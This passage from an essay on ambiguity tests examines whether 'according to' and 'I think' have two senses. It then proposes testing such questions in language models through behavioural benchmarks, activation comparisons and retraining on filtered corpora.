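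The test works better on a different pair of senses. In "The fee varies according to age", "according to" means "depending on". "The fee varies according to age and the city's website" is odd if the website is meant as the source of the information. Part of the oddity may be grammatical, since "according to age" describes how the fee varies and "according to the website" applies to the whole statement. Still, "according to" seems to be polysemous, with the senses "depending on" and "as stated by". This doesn't support the trained-mode hypothesis, because the dispute is about two ways of stating what a source says.

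### Odd sentences without ambiguity

A sentence can fail an identity test even though none of its words is ambiguous. "*War and Peace* is well-written, as is my last e-mail" sounds strange, which Liebesman and Magidor attribute to mentioning such different things together. "According to the Royal Observatory and a man in the pub, there will be an eclipse on Friday" might sound strange for the same reason. If so, the strangeness comes from the difference between the sources and isn't evidence that "according to" has two meanings.

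Sarcasm causes more systematic errors. "Grobman is a real genius, and so is Chomsky" is hard to take as sarcastic about Grobman and sincere about Chomsky. The test therefore implies that "genius" has a second meaning, "exceptionally stupid person". Metaphors would create endless meanings in the same way, because a speaker can use almost any sentence as a metaphor.

Zwicky and Sadock explain these cases by saying that listeners expect speakers to mean what they say. Once a speaker openly stops doing so, listeners assume the sarcasm or metaphor will continue. The reverse order is easier, since a speaker can begin sincerely and end with an insult. True ambiguity shouldn't depend on the order.

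One useful check is to write the sentence out in full, so that no phrase has to apply to both subjects. It is still hard to read "Irving has jumped into a pit of alligators, and Gebhardt has jumped into a pit of alligators" as metaphorical in the first half and literal in the second. The restriction must therefore come from how listeners follow a conversation, not from one phrase needing two meanings at once. Tests of sarcastic attributions, such as "According to my genius of a brother, it will rain", need the same check.

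### Two senses without any oddity

An identity test can also miss related senses, because a sentence can combine them without sounding odd. "Lunch was delicious but took a long time" sounds normal, although "delicious" describes the food and "took a long time" describes the meal as an event. Linguists call this copredication, the use of one noun with descriptions that seem to apply to different kinds of thing.

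Emanuel Viebahn argues from such cases in *Ambiguity and Zeugma* (2018) that the absence of zeugma is not evidence against ambiguity. This matters because philosophers usually apply the test to words with related senses, since words like "bank" are obviously ambiguous without it.

Liebesman and Magidor think this objection relies on a disputed account of copredication. In "The book on the shelf is a bestseller", "book" seems to refer to both a physical copy and the text that sold well. But they argue that a text can also be on a shelf, by having a copy there, so "book" could mean the text throughout. Another theory treats a book as a combination of the copy and the text, which also gives "book" just one sense in the sentence.

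Even if they are right, a normal-sounding sentence shows only that the word has a single sense in that sentence. Suppose the shelf holds one red copy of *War and Peace*. Someone could truthfully say that the book on the shelf is red, or that it was printed in millions of copies. Yet Liebesman and Magidor find it odd to say "The book on the shelf is red and was printed in millions of copies." They take this as evidence that "book" has two senses, even though the sentence about the bestseller sounds normal.

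Michelle Liu's examples make the results look even less predictable. "The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation" is acceptable, but "The school caught fire when visiting the museum" is odd. Both sentences use "school" to mean the building and the people in it, so the second can't be odd just because it mixes the two senses.

One acceptable sentence with "according to" therefore can't show that the phrase always has the same meaning. More examples would be better evidence, but the problem would remain that the vouching meaning includes the reporting one.

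### The translation test

If an English expression has two meanings, some other languages might use a separate word for each. Several philosophers have argued that "know how to" is ambiguous because languages such as Russian, German and Turkish have different expressions for knowing a fact about how to do something and being able to do it. If no language has separate expressions for two proposed meanings, that counts against treating the English expression as ambiguous.

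Michelle Liu describes two problems with testing for ambiguity by checking whether other languages use different words for each sense. Mandarin has different words for a father's mother (*nǎinai*) and a mother's mother (*wàipó*), but the English word "grandmother" isn't ambiguous, because it has one general meaning that covers both. The test could also miss the separate senses of a polysemous word, because they might be so naturally connected that every language uses one word for them.

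German supports the distinction between the two senses of "according to" in the example about fees, because it uses *je nach* for "according to age" and *laut* for "according to the website". But *laut* doesn't separate vouching from reporting, since someone can introduce a forecast with it whether or not they believe the forecast.

A Turkish translator of "According to the municipality, the water was cut off" may have to choose between the verb endings *-DI* and *-mIş*, and in Karakaş and Şimşek's experiment, people chose *-DI* more often after trustworthy sources. This is weak evidence for two meanings because, as with "grandmother", the translator has to specify something that the English sentence leaves open. The choice also affects the verb, not the phrase that names the source.

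English itself has a phrase that commits the speaker to what the source says, "as the almanac says". Zwicky and Sadock warn against drawing conclusions from such contrasts. English distinguishes "king" from "queen", which makes it plausible that a word could have separate male and female senses, but it doesn't follow that "person" has them. Similarly, "as the almanac says" shows that a phrase can express endorsement, but not whether "according to" also does. The translation test therefore offers no clear support for a sense of "according to" in which the speaker vouches for the claim, though a few languages are too small a sample to rule one out.

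### Kripke's imaginary language

Saul Kripke devised his test for a dispute about descriptions such as "the man drinking a martini". At a party, someone can ask "Who is the man drinking a martini?" and be understood even if the man is drinking water. One explanation is that "the" has a second meaning, which lets speakers pick out the person they have in mind whether or not the description fits. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* set out the alternative, that what the speaker refers to can differ from what the words refer to.

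In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), Kripke asks what would happen in a language that lacked the disputed meaning. The test has three steps:

1. Stipulate a language in which the expression has only the simpler meaning. "The man drinking a martini" then applies only to a man who really is drinking one.
2. Ask whether its speakers would still use the expression in the puzzling way. They would, because they would sometimes mistake water for a martini, and their listeners would still see whom they meant.
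3. If so, the same use in English is no evidence that English has the extra meaning.

The test applies Grice's advice against multiplying senses. For "according to", we can imagine a language in which the phrase means only that the source says so. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella asks if it will rain, and a friend replies, "According to the almanac, yes." The almanac's forecast would be useless to her unless it were some guide to the weather, so she infers that her friend thinks it is worth considering. She may also infer that he doesn't know for himself. Both inferences would arise even though the phrase doesn't vouch for the source, so finding them in English is no evidence that the English phrase has a vouching sense.

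This result bears more directly on the dispute than the others because it concerns the pragmatic account's claim that one meaning and some inference are enough. But it only removes an argument for a second meaning. English could still have the extra meaning that the imaginary language lacks, and Kripke described his conclusions as methodological, not substantive.

Habit is the main reason to think "according to" might have a second meaning that vouches for the source. Michelle Liu reports that Michael Devitt argues that using "the" to pick out a particular person is a regular, conventional practice. Listeners could have worked out this use afresh each time, but perhaps they no longer need to. The same might be true of "according to" if people had used it often enough to vouch for reliable sources. The contradiction test gives some reason to doubt this, since "no" is still a poor answer when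 the almanac predicts rain and is wrong.

### "I think" as a belief and as a hedge

"I think the bridge opened in 1932" can report the speaker's belief or hedge an answer about the bridge, depending on the question asked. A few of the test results in this case look more like ambiguity.

"I think it opened in 1932, but it didn't" sounds absurd because the speaker asserts both halves together, as in Moore's paradox. The absurdity doesn't show that "think" implies truth, since both halves could be true of someone who holds a false belief. It disappears in the past tense, as in "I thought it opened in 1932, but it didn't."

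"I don't think it opened in 1932; I *know* it did" is a more promising example, but it gives little support to a separate hedging meaning of "think". Anyone who knows something also thinks it, so the speaker seems to deny a narrower meaning, "think without being sure", just as "That isn't a dog; it's a bitch" denies the narrower meaning "male dog". But people also say "I'm not hungry; I'm starving" to reject "hungry" as too weak, and nobody concludes that "hungry" has a second meaning that excludes starvation. The same explanation works for "think", so the contradiction test can indicate ambiguity where there is none.

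Zwicky and Sadock begin their paper with an ordinary negative, "I don't think she's bald", which can mean that the speaker has no such belief or that the speaker believes she isn't bald. Hedged denials are usually understood in the second way. "I don't think it opened in 1932" normally suggests that it opened in some other year. The two understandings would be hard to tell apart with an identity test, because someone who consistently believes that a woman isn't bald also lacks the belief that she is.

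The same problem affects "I think it opened in 1932, and so does Maria." The speaker is hedging an answer, while Maria is only said to have a belief. The sentence sounds fine, so the belief meaning is enough for both clauses. On van Elswyk's account, it would sound fine even if "think" had a separate hedging sense, because a speaker who hedges with "I think" must hold the belief, and so the hedging use includes the belief report.

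Swedish has several verbs for "think", including *tycker* for opinions, as in "I think the bridge is beautiful", and *tror* for beliefs about matters of fact, as in "I think the bridge opened in 1932." Speakers would use *tror* both to report a belief about the date and to hedge an answer about it. So the translation test supports a distinction between opinion and factual belief, but not between reporting and hedging.

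Kripke's test favours a single meaning for "I think". In a language where "I think" only reported beliefs, someone who asked for a date and heard "I think 1932" would, strictly speaking, be told only what the speaker believed. But the listener would assume that the speaker meant to answer the question and couldn't claim to know, and so would interpret the belief report as a hedge.

Word order provides some evidence on the other side. Zwicky and Sadock note that "the shooting of the hunters last week" can mean that the hunters shot or that someone shot them, whereas "last week's shooting of the hunters" allows only the second reading. The meaning of "last week" can't explain this, so they infer that the two readings have different structures. Position also restricts "I think". At the end of a sentence, as in "It opened in 1932, I think", it naturally hedges a claim about the bridge and rarely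 reports something about the speaker. But here the position explains the restriction, because it makes the opening date the main claim. We would need a separate hedging meaning only if there were some restriction that position didn't explain.

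## Applying ambiguity tests to neural models

Ambiguity tests depend on people's judgments about which sentences sound odd or contradictory. Researchers can get such judgments from a language model too, but they can also examine its activations or retrain it on different text.

Suppose we want to know how a model handles the word "ball". If we ask it whether "The ball is spherical and took place at noon" sounds odd, a good answer shows that it has learned a fact about English. The answer doesn't show how the model processes the sentence, since many processes could produce the same answer. Comparing the model's activations for "ball" in sentences about toys and about dances shows what information about the two meanings is available to it, but not whether it uses that information. Training a second model on text in which "ball" never means a dance can show which features of the text caused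 the first model's behavior.

### What models report about ambiguity

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 sentence pairs. Labels show whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and an ambiguous pair has more than one correct label. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car" if the speaker is breaking bad news, but not if the speaker is only worried.

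The models of the time did badly. When asked to write out the different readings of a sentence, GPT-4 gave answers that crowdworkers judged correct 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the readings in the benchmark. It also answered only 63% of true-or-false questions about possible readings correctly, when guessing would get 50%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 agreed that the sentence could mean either one, but also that the sentence could *only* mean the first and could *only* mean the second.

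Another of their tests didn't ask for judgments. For each clear rewording of an ambiguous sentence, Liu and colleagues had the model write 100 continuations and calculated:

gap = average of ln(probability after the rewording / probability after the ambiguous sentence)

A small gap means that the ambiguous sentence allows that reading. Each true reading should have a smaller gap than a false rewording, which the researchers made by changing a noun, such as "school" to "library". FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model, passed this test for 81% of the sentences, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Yet crowdworkers had judged none of its written-out readings correct. The test is fairly easy, since changing a noun also changes the topic, and the probabilities can depend on style as well as meaning. Still, a distinction can evidently affect a model's predictions even when the model can't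 describe it.

Later studies use different tests, so we can't compare their figures directly with GPT-4's 32%. Reasoning before answering seems to help. *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, revised 2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 far outperformed GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 at linguistic analysis, including distinguishing the readings of ambiguous structures. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests words such as "here" and "this", whose reference depends on the situation. GPT-5-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 0.31 at its lowest reasoning effort to 0.90 at its highest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 0.97 at every effort level, but the study lists it as the authoring model, which may have given it an advantage.

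Asking a model about ambiguity can also make it report ambiguity that isn't there. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) asked ten models from 2023 to 2025 to classify questions as ambiguous or not. "Who was the president?", for example, is ambiguous because the answer depends on the year. Many of the models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. The open models in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) invented far-fetched readings when told to explain a sentence's meanings. A model might likewise produce a second meaning for "according to" just because someone asked for one.

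In *Trick or Neat* (2025), changing the prompt raised one small open model's accuracy on a set of ambiguous sentences from 18% to 82%. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 could work out what clear pronouns referred to and detect ambiguous ones, but couldn't do both well at once.

Models often don't mention an ambiguity unless someone asks about it. When Su and Cardie simply gave models the questions, the models nearly always answered. Even those that asked for clarification the most did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) reports similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which tried to answer at once and often assumed the wrong meaning. But a model that doesn't ask may still have noticed the ambiguity. People working together on a task in *Referential ambiguity and clarification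 requests* (2025) also rarely asked about ambiguous wording, and usually acted on one reading.

Even an accurate judgment about a sentence may be poor evidence of how a model produces its own sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) distinguishes two ways of testing a model's grammar. A researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives to "The keys are" and "The keys is", or ask it which is correct. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) used both methods on 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Both gave accurate results, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than the answers of another model with nearly identical knowledge would be expected to.

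One explanation is that models answer such questions from factual knowledge about language rather than by introspection. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) discusses this possibility but notes that it rests on a failure to find introspection, which is weaker than evidence that introspection is absent. For now, a model's opinion about "according to" is better evidence about English than about how the model processes the phrase.

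### Comparing activations across sentences

In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) tested whether a model's activations reflect the distinctions people make between senses. They wrote short sentences for 28 nouns with related senses, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" (the organization) and "The newspaper got wet from the rain" (the object). Some people rated how similar a noun's meaning was in two sentences. Others rated how acceptable the sentences sounded when combined, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief and got wet from the rain." The second task is the copredication test with a sliding scale instead of a yes-or-no answer.

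The researchers then compared the ratings with the activations of several language models. The best match to people's similarity ratings came from BERT Large, a model from 2018. They measured how closely its activations for the noun pointed in the same direction in two sentences, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. These are the average scores, with the human ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

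| How the noun's meaning compares in the two sentences | Similarity rated by people | Acceptability of the combined sentence | Similarity of BERT Large's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

BERT's scores put the three groups in the same order as people did. Across individual pairs, the scores correlated at 0.69 with the similarity ratings and 0.55 with the acceptability ratings. The two sets of human ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other, so BERT matched the similarity ratings about as well as the copredication test did.

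However, part of that match comes from including unrelated meanings, which are easy to tell apart. In an earlier study of the smaller BERT Base, Haber and Poesio found a correlation of only 0.21. They list the lack of unrelated meanings as one of several possible reasons for the low correlation.

The activations also didn't give a reliable count of senses. A program that sorted each noun's activations into groups produced more groups than there are traditional senses, averaging 3.5 or 4.2 per noun depending on the settings. For "newspaper", it separated the organization from the physical object but split the sentences about the newspaper's content between those two groups.

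This method is also harder to apply to "according to" in a chatbot, because most chatbots process text from left to right, while BERT uses the words on both sides of a noun. Haber and Poesio left out GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, because every test sentence began with "The" and the noun, so the noun's activations were identical in all of them. Similarly, if a sentence begins "According to the almanac", the activations at "according to" can't reflect which source follows. Researchers would have to compare activations later in the sentence, where information about the phrase is mixed with information about the almanac.

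### Grindrod on stored meanings and context

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) thinks that a theory of meaning is built into the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod assumes for the sake of argument that these models interpret language by assigning lists of numbers to words, and asks what theory of meaning would match how they do it.

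A transformer stores one list of numbers, called a token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Every occurrence of "bank" starts with the same list. Each layer then changes the list through attention, which mixes in information from other words. Training determines which words matter most and what information they contribute. "Bank" will therefore have a different list after "She sat on the muddy" than after "She deposited the cheque at the".

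Grindrod uses this to combine two positions that philosophers usually oppose. Semantic minimalists think words have stable literal meanings, while radical contextualists think a word's stored meaning is never enough to determine its contribution to a claim. For instance, whether "The leaves are green" is true of brown leaves painted green may depend on why the speaker mentions their colour. The token embedding resembles a stable meaning because it is the same kind of object as the lists the model computes in context. But attention almost always changes it, as a contextualist would expect.

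According to Grindrod, a transformer starts with one core representation of a word and can shift it to any of indefinitely many nearby readings. This leaves no obvious place for a list of separate senses. The model treats "bank", which has unrelated meanings, in the same way as "book", which has related ones. Grindrod illustrates this with the token embedding for "rock" in a version of BERT, where the words with the most similar embeddings include "stone" and "boulder", but also "pop" and "punk".

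"Rock" has a single stored representation but at least two meanings, so a single representation isn't evidence that a word has only one meaning. A different list in each context doesn't show that a word is ambiguous either, because attention changes the lists for unambiguous words too. Grindrod also notes that a single embedding might contain information about how many meanings a word has. In an earlier study he reviews, a classifier could detect whether a word was ambiguous from its embedding, though that study used an older kind of model.

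The argument doesn't favour either account of attribution phrases. "According to" is usually at least two tokens, so it has no stored embedding of its own, and any representation of the phrase as a unit has to form in later layers. Attention could produce a special response to those two words or combine their meaning with the source and the question. The architecture allows both, and only training determines which one a model learns.

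### Turning Kripke's thought experiment into training data

Kripke's test asks whether an expression would still have its puzzling use in a language that gave it only the simpler meaning. With language models, researchers could try this by training a model on such a language. The following design is a proposal:

1. Take a large collection of ordinary text and rewrite the passages that contain "according to". Keep the phrase only where the subject is what the source says, as in an answer to "What does the almanac predict?"
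2. Where the original writer endorses the source, replace the phrase with an invented word, "dorran". "Dorran the almanac, it will rain" means that the almanac predicts rain and is right to.
3. Train one model on the rewritten text and an identical model on the original text.
4. Show both models a conversation in which one person asks "Will it rain?" and the other replies "According to the almanac, yes." Compare the probabilities of continuations such as "so take an umbrella" (endorsement) and "but I wouldn't count on it" (distance).

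If the phrase still makes the first model favour one of these continuations, the model can't have learned this from examples of "according to" in that use. It would have to infer the effect from the phrase's neutral meaning, the question and what it has learned from the rest of the text about how people communicate, which would support the pragmatic account. If only the second model shows the effect, it probably learned it from how people use the phrase. That would fit a trained mode, but also an ordinary second meaning that exists by convention.

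The invented word creates a complication, because a speaker who avoids "dorran" may seem to be withholding endorsement. The worked model of pragmatic inference predicts how much this should matter. With just the plain statement as an alternative, hearing "according to" lowered the probability that the speaker vouches for the claim from 1/2 to 1/4. If "dorran" is also available and signals vouching as clearly as the plain statement, a vouching speaker gives the three options weights of 1, 1 and 1/2. She then uses "according to" one time in five, and the listener's probability becomes:

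(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/6

So the first model could show less endorsement than the second even if both reason pragmatically. A third model, trained on text with neutral uses of "according to" but without "dorran", would separate the effect of the rival word from that of removing endorsing uses.

Linguists distinguish two ways training text can discourage a use of an expression. A rival expression can take its place (preemption), or the expression can appear so often in other uses that the new one seems unlikely (entrenchment). *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most studies with altered training text test what helps models generalize and leave out what blocks them. The third model would address this gap for "according to".

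Researchers already use much of the method to study grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes filtered corpus training, in which researchers remove every sentence that contains a certain pattern and compare a model trained on the remaining text with one trained on all of it. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) applies a similar approach to phrases like "a lovely three weeks", where a singular "a" comes before a plural noun. Models could still learn this pattern after the researchers removed examples of it.

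The closest precedent on the pragmatic side is *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022), which studies text written by simulated speakers who follow Grice's principles. As *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains, these speakers prefer informative sentences but avoid long or complex ones. They therefore have little reason to say something that already follows from what they just said. Merrill and colleagues proved that which sentences imply which others could be recovered from a model that predicts such text perfectly. They also recovered such relations from models they trained on this kind of text.

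Simulated speakers would help with the hardest part of the proposal, deciding which uses of "according to" endorse the source. In real text, someone would have to judge each case, and those judgments could presuppose one side of the dispute. With simulated speakers, researchers would set each speaker's beliefs and therefore know them. But the models would learn from an artificial language, so the results might not hold for web text.

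The first model could also learn the use that the researchers tried to remove, by generalizing from sentences left in the text. People endorse sources with phrases like "the almanac says", and a model might extend this use to the similar phrase "according to". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) offers a way to check for this. It removes direct examples of a grammatical pattern, estimates which 60,000 of the remaining sentences contributed most to learning the pattern, and retrains the model without them. This check matters because models may not generalize from indirect examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that models in one study learned to use invented words from direct examples but failed to generalize from indirect ones. Some earlier successes with filtered text may therefore have depended on direct examples that the filters missed.

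A negative result would also be hard to interpret if the models were too small to draw any pragmatic inferences, as GPT-2 seemed to be in Pan and Kehler's tests. The researchers should first confirm that both models can draw another pragmatic inference, such as from "some" to "not all".

### What the two accounts predict

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but most of the other tests need only an existing model. In the table, "effect" means the change, relative to a plain answer, in how strongly the model treats the speaker as vouching for the claim.

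| Test | Trained mode | Pragmatic inference |
|---|---|---|
| *Rare paraphrase:* replace "according to the almanac" with "going by what the almanac has printed" | The effect shrinks, even if the model understands the paraphrase | The effect stays about the same |
| *Cancellation:* add "and I've checked, so I'm sure it's right" | Part of the effect remains | The effect nearly disappears |
| *Changed question:* ask "What does the almanac say?" instead of "Will it rain?" | The effect stays about the same | The effect nearly disappears |
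| *Changed source:* give the almanac a better or worse record | The effect changes little | The effect changes with the record |
| *Copied activations:* replace the paraphrase's activations with those from the familiar phrase | The effect grows to match the familiar phrase's | The effect changes little |
| *Retraining:* remove endorsing uses of "according to" from the training text | The effect shrinks or disappears | An effect still arises, adjusted for any rival word |

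These predictions follow from the strongest version of each account. A model could use a trained shortcut in familiar situations and pragmatic inference elsewhere, and the results would then fall in between.

In *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, Cho and Kim (2024) varied the question before a sentence to test whether BERT and GPT-2 take "some" to mean "not all". BERT performed consistently whatever the question, while GPT-2 had difficulty with the kind of question that called for the inference. Cho and Kim conclude that "not all" is built into BERT's representation of "some", whereas GPT-2 depends on context. But a model could also give consistent results because the question doesn't affect its answers at all. Researchers testing "according to" should therefore check that changing the question affects the model's other answers before they count a constant effect as evidence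 for a trained mode.

Copying activations is a stricter test than steering because it uses a state that occurs naturally. Suppose the familiar phrase "According to the almanac," lowers the probability that the speaker vouches for the claim to 25%, while a paraphrase lowers it to 35%. Keeping the question and the source the same, researchers can copy the activations at the end of the familiar phrase to the end of the paraphrase. If the probability falls to 25%, those activations carry the extra effect of the familiar wording. As a control, copying activations from a second paraphrase should leave the probability near 35%. If it also falls to 25%, the copying itself may be causing the change.

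### Objections to the approach

Differences in activations are easy to find because activations respond to any difference in context. If we sorted sentences containing "according to" by whether the source is trusted, we would probably find two clusters, but they might reflect only the difference in sources, not two senses of the phrase. In Haber and Poesio's results, the similarity of BERT's activations was 0.16 below the maximum of 1 for related senses. It was 0.12 below when the sense stayed the same and only the rest of the sentence changed, so context alone could account for three-quarters of the drop.

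The best reply is to compare the clusters for "according to" with those for a phrase that nobody thinks is ambiguous, such as "on page nine of." "On page nine of the almanac" and "on page nine of my horoscope" also mention sources that people trust to different degrees. If activations after these phrases separate just as clearly, the clusters for "according to" aren't evidence of two senses. If the clusters for "according to" separate more clearly, researchers still have to show, for example by copying activations, that the difference affects what the model writes.

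A model's judgments may also repeat what linguists have written. Zwicky and Sadock's examples were published in 1975, so a model may have learned their conclusions along with the sentences. This is a strong objection to asking a model about well-known examples, and the results from Song and colleagues strengthen it. Using new sentences helps a little, but a model that has learned the theory can apply it to them.

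Researchers can avoid the problem by giving a model words that no linguist has discussed. They could add two invented nouns to the training text, one with two unrelated meanings and one with a single general meaning. They would then test whether the model assigns a lower probability to sentences that combine two uses of a noun when that noun is ambiguous. Because they chose how many meanings each noun has, they could also measure how often the test gives the wrong answer. If the test can't distinguish these two nouns, researchers shouldn't use it to settle a dispute about "according to".

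The hardest objection to answer is that a model may have no definite number of senses for a word. In *Shades of meaning*, Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) found that BERT's activations distinguish words with unrelated meanings, related senses and a single meaning. But the psychological theory that guided their study places these categories on a continuum, with no particular distance at which related senses become separate meanings. They note that teams of lexicographers can spend months dividing a word like "run" into senses and still produce a subjective result. The number of clusters likewise depends on settings the researcher chooses.

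But continuous activations can produce distinct behaviours, just as a thermostat measures temperature on a continuous scale and turns the heating either on or off. Researchers could test this by blending the activations from a neutral use of "according to" with those from an endorsing use, in steps of 10%. A sudden change in the model's output at one step would suggest two distinct ways of handling the phrase. If the output changed gradually, there would be little reason to say that the model has two senses rather than one or five. Even then, the dispute about a trained mode would remain meaningful, because researchers can compare the phrase with a rare paraphrase to measure how much the familiar wording adds, and this doesn't require counting senses.
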